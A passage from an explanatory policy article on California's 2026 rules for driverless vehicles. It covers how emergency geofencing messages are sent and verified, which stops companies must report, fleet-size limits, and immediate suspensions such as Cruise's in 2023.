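Agencies have to prepare before they can use the system. After an official gives notice that they want to send messages, the company has 30 business days (about six weeks) to supply the information needed. A city that gave notice on 1 July 2026 could still have been waiting when dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio three days later. Crowds at a scheduled fireworks show also may not meet the definition of an emergency, which refers to a sudden and unexpected occurrence.

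### How a company can tell that a message is genuine

The regulations do not specify how to verify a geofencing message. The May 2024 bill described it as a message sent by "commonly available communication methods", and the January draft of the testing rules contains the same phrase. So an ordinary phone call or email might qualify, and a stranger can fake either.

The closest safeguard against forged geofencing messages is a certification that the vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". This may not help, because the forger would deceive the company into sending the cars a real command with a valid signature.

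The six-week preparation period is a good time to solve this. The company could give each agency its own login and record a phone number for calling it back. It could also encourage agencies to send every message through a dispatch centre, so that the company has to recognise a few dozen senders instead of thousands of officers. Officers on the street would lose some time passing their requests to the centre.

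How much a company should check a message before acting on it depends on the size of the area the message covers. Suppose a city's officials send 200 genuine messages a year about single blocks and pranksters send two (these figures are invented). A message about a single block would then be 99 percent likely to be genuine. Obeying a false one would cause a few detours, while delaying action on a genuine one could block a fire engine, so the company should act at once and check afterwards.

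If a genuine message covering a whole city arrives once in five years and a forged one once in ten, the chance that any such message is genuine is only two in three. Obeying a forgery would take the entire service off the road. The company can check the message with a one-minute call to a registered number, which fits within the two-minute limit, and can stop accepting new trips during the call.

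The regulations set no maximum size for an area. If a company's depots are inside a city, its cars could not literally obey a message to leave the city, so the company and the city should agree in advance what such a message means. The sensible meaning would be that cars pull over and park, then return to the depot in groups.

### Which stops companies must report

Companies must send the department a quarterly report of vehicle immobilizations. Under the January draft, an immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a human, either at the scene or remotely. The California Public Utilities Commission's "stoppage event" is much broader because it can include a car that later drives on by itself.

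During the San Francisco blackout, at most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events would count as immobilizations under the department's definition, and fewer after excluding the retrieved cars that had already parked out of the way.

The narrower count leaves out some serious cases. Under California's rules, the nearly two-hour stop of Lu's car in Wuhan would not count as an immobilization unless a remote driver had moved the car. The May 2024 bill would have required companies to report how often a car stopped automatically because it detected that its ability to drive was impaired. That count would probably have included more of the stops that delay traffic, but also many harmless ones.

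An analyst could quickly see from the department's reports whether 60 cars had stopped within the same ten minutes, because commercial operators must give the time, coordinates and vehicle identification number for each immobilization. If the reporting duty began when the regulations were approved, the first report covers July to September 2026 and should include any cars that crews had to retrieve after the Fourth of July.

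Police have a second way to record a badly placed stop. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. Under the May 2024 bill, officers would have issued the manufacturer an ordinary citation. The section of the regulations on these notices sets no fine, so the notice gives the department evidence but does not repay a city for moving the car.

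### Limits on fleet size and area

The department can restrict a company without shutting it down. It can reduce the number of cars the company runs each day in a given area, remove streets, road types or weather conditions from the permit, cut the hours of service, or require a person in each car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Its order barring Waymo from freeways in November 2026 disrupted service far less than a full suspension would have.

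A cap on the fleet could keep requests from overloading remote assistants. In the earlier example of 800 cars that each made three requests an hour, a cap slightly below 600 cars would have prevented a lasting queue.

The department has to impose such a cap, however, because growth alone does not trigger a review. A company needs fresh approval to drive in new areas, on new types of road, at new hours, with a new model or at a maximum speed more than 15 mph (24 km/h) higher. But it could go from 1,000 cars to 8,000 on the same streets without applying again, although it may give its expected fleet size in its safety case.

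The extra permits for large fleets that Koopman and Cummings proposed would address this weakness. San Francisco's mayor also called on the state to tighten its rules after the blackout. The Public Utilities Commission could consider the question in its current rulemaking on paid robotaxi rides, despite Waymo's objection. A threshold based on cars per square kilometre would fit the problem better than a statewide total, because a stopped fleet blocks particular streets.

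| Measure in California | Who can use it | Time limit | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the company | Emergency officials | Answer within 30 seconds | The car or cars the caller identifies |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency officials | Direction to the fleet within two minutes | One company's cars in or near an area |
| Immediate restriction or suspension | DMV | Takes effect on notice | Part or all of a company's fleet in the state |
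| Ordinary suspension | DMV | 30 days' notice | The company's permit |

### Suspending a whole fleet

Cruise is the clearest example of a fleet stopped by legal order. On 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. Two days later, it voluntarily paused its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

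Three weeks is too long when a fault endangers people now. But unlike a radio command, a suspension goes to the company's managers, who can end trips in an orderly way and return the cars to the depot without having to stop any in a traffic lane. An attacker would also find a suspension hard to forge, because the company has time to telephone the department to verify it.

The regulations do not specify what should happen to cars that are carrying passengers when the department orders an immediate suspension. On a strict reading, the company would have to stop operating them at once, wherever they were. The department could avoid this by stating in each order that cars may finish their trips and drive to the depot, unless the driving itself is the danger.

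The 2026 regulations changed the grounds for suspending a permit immediately. In 2023 the department could do so if it judged from the vehicles' performance that they were not safe for the public. It now has to find an imminent hazard, which the January draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. Repeatedly blocking traffic without hurting anyone might not meet that test, in which case the department could give 30 days' notice instead.

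The department can still order an immediate suspension on other grounds, including misrepresenting safety information, which it also accused Cruise of doing, and an open federal recall of the driving system. A suspension based on a recall may cover only the recalled cars, but that could be every car in a fleet that runs the same software. Waymo's recall in November 2026 may have allowed the department to order such a suspension, but it chose the freeway ban.

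A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate suspension, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles must hold it within 21 days of the request. The fleet stays off the road in the meantime. The suspension lasts until the department is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, which may never happen. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides in California when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

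China responded to the Wuhan outage by suspending service in the city, which took cars off the road. It also reportedly froze new permits in April 2026, which could keep fleets from growing but did not remove cars already in service. The freeze is the better tool when regulators suspect a weakness that all companies share, because it limits how many cars the next failure can affect while existing services continue.
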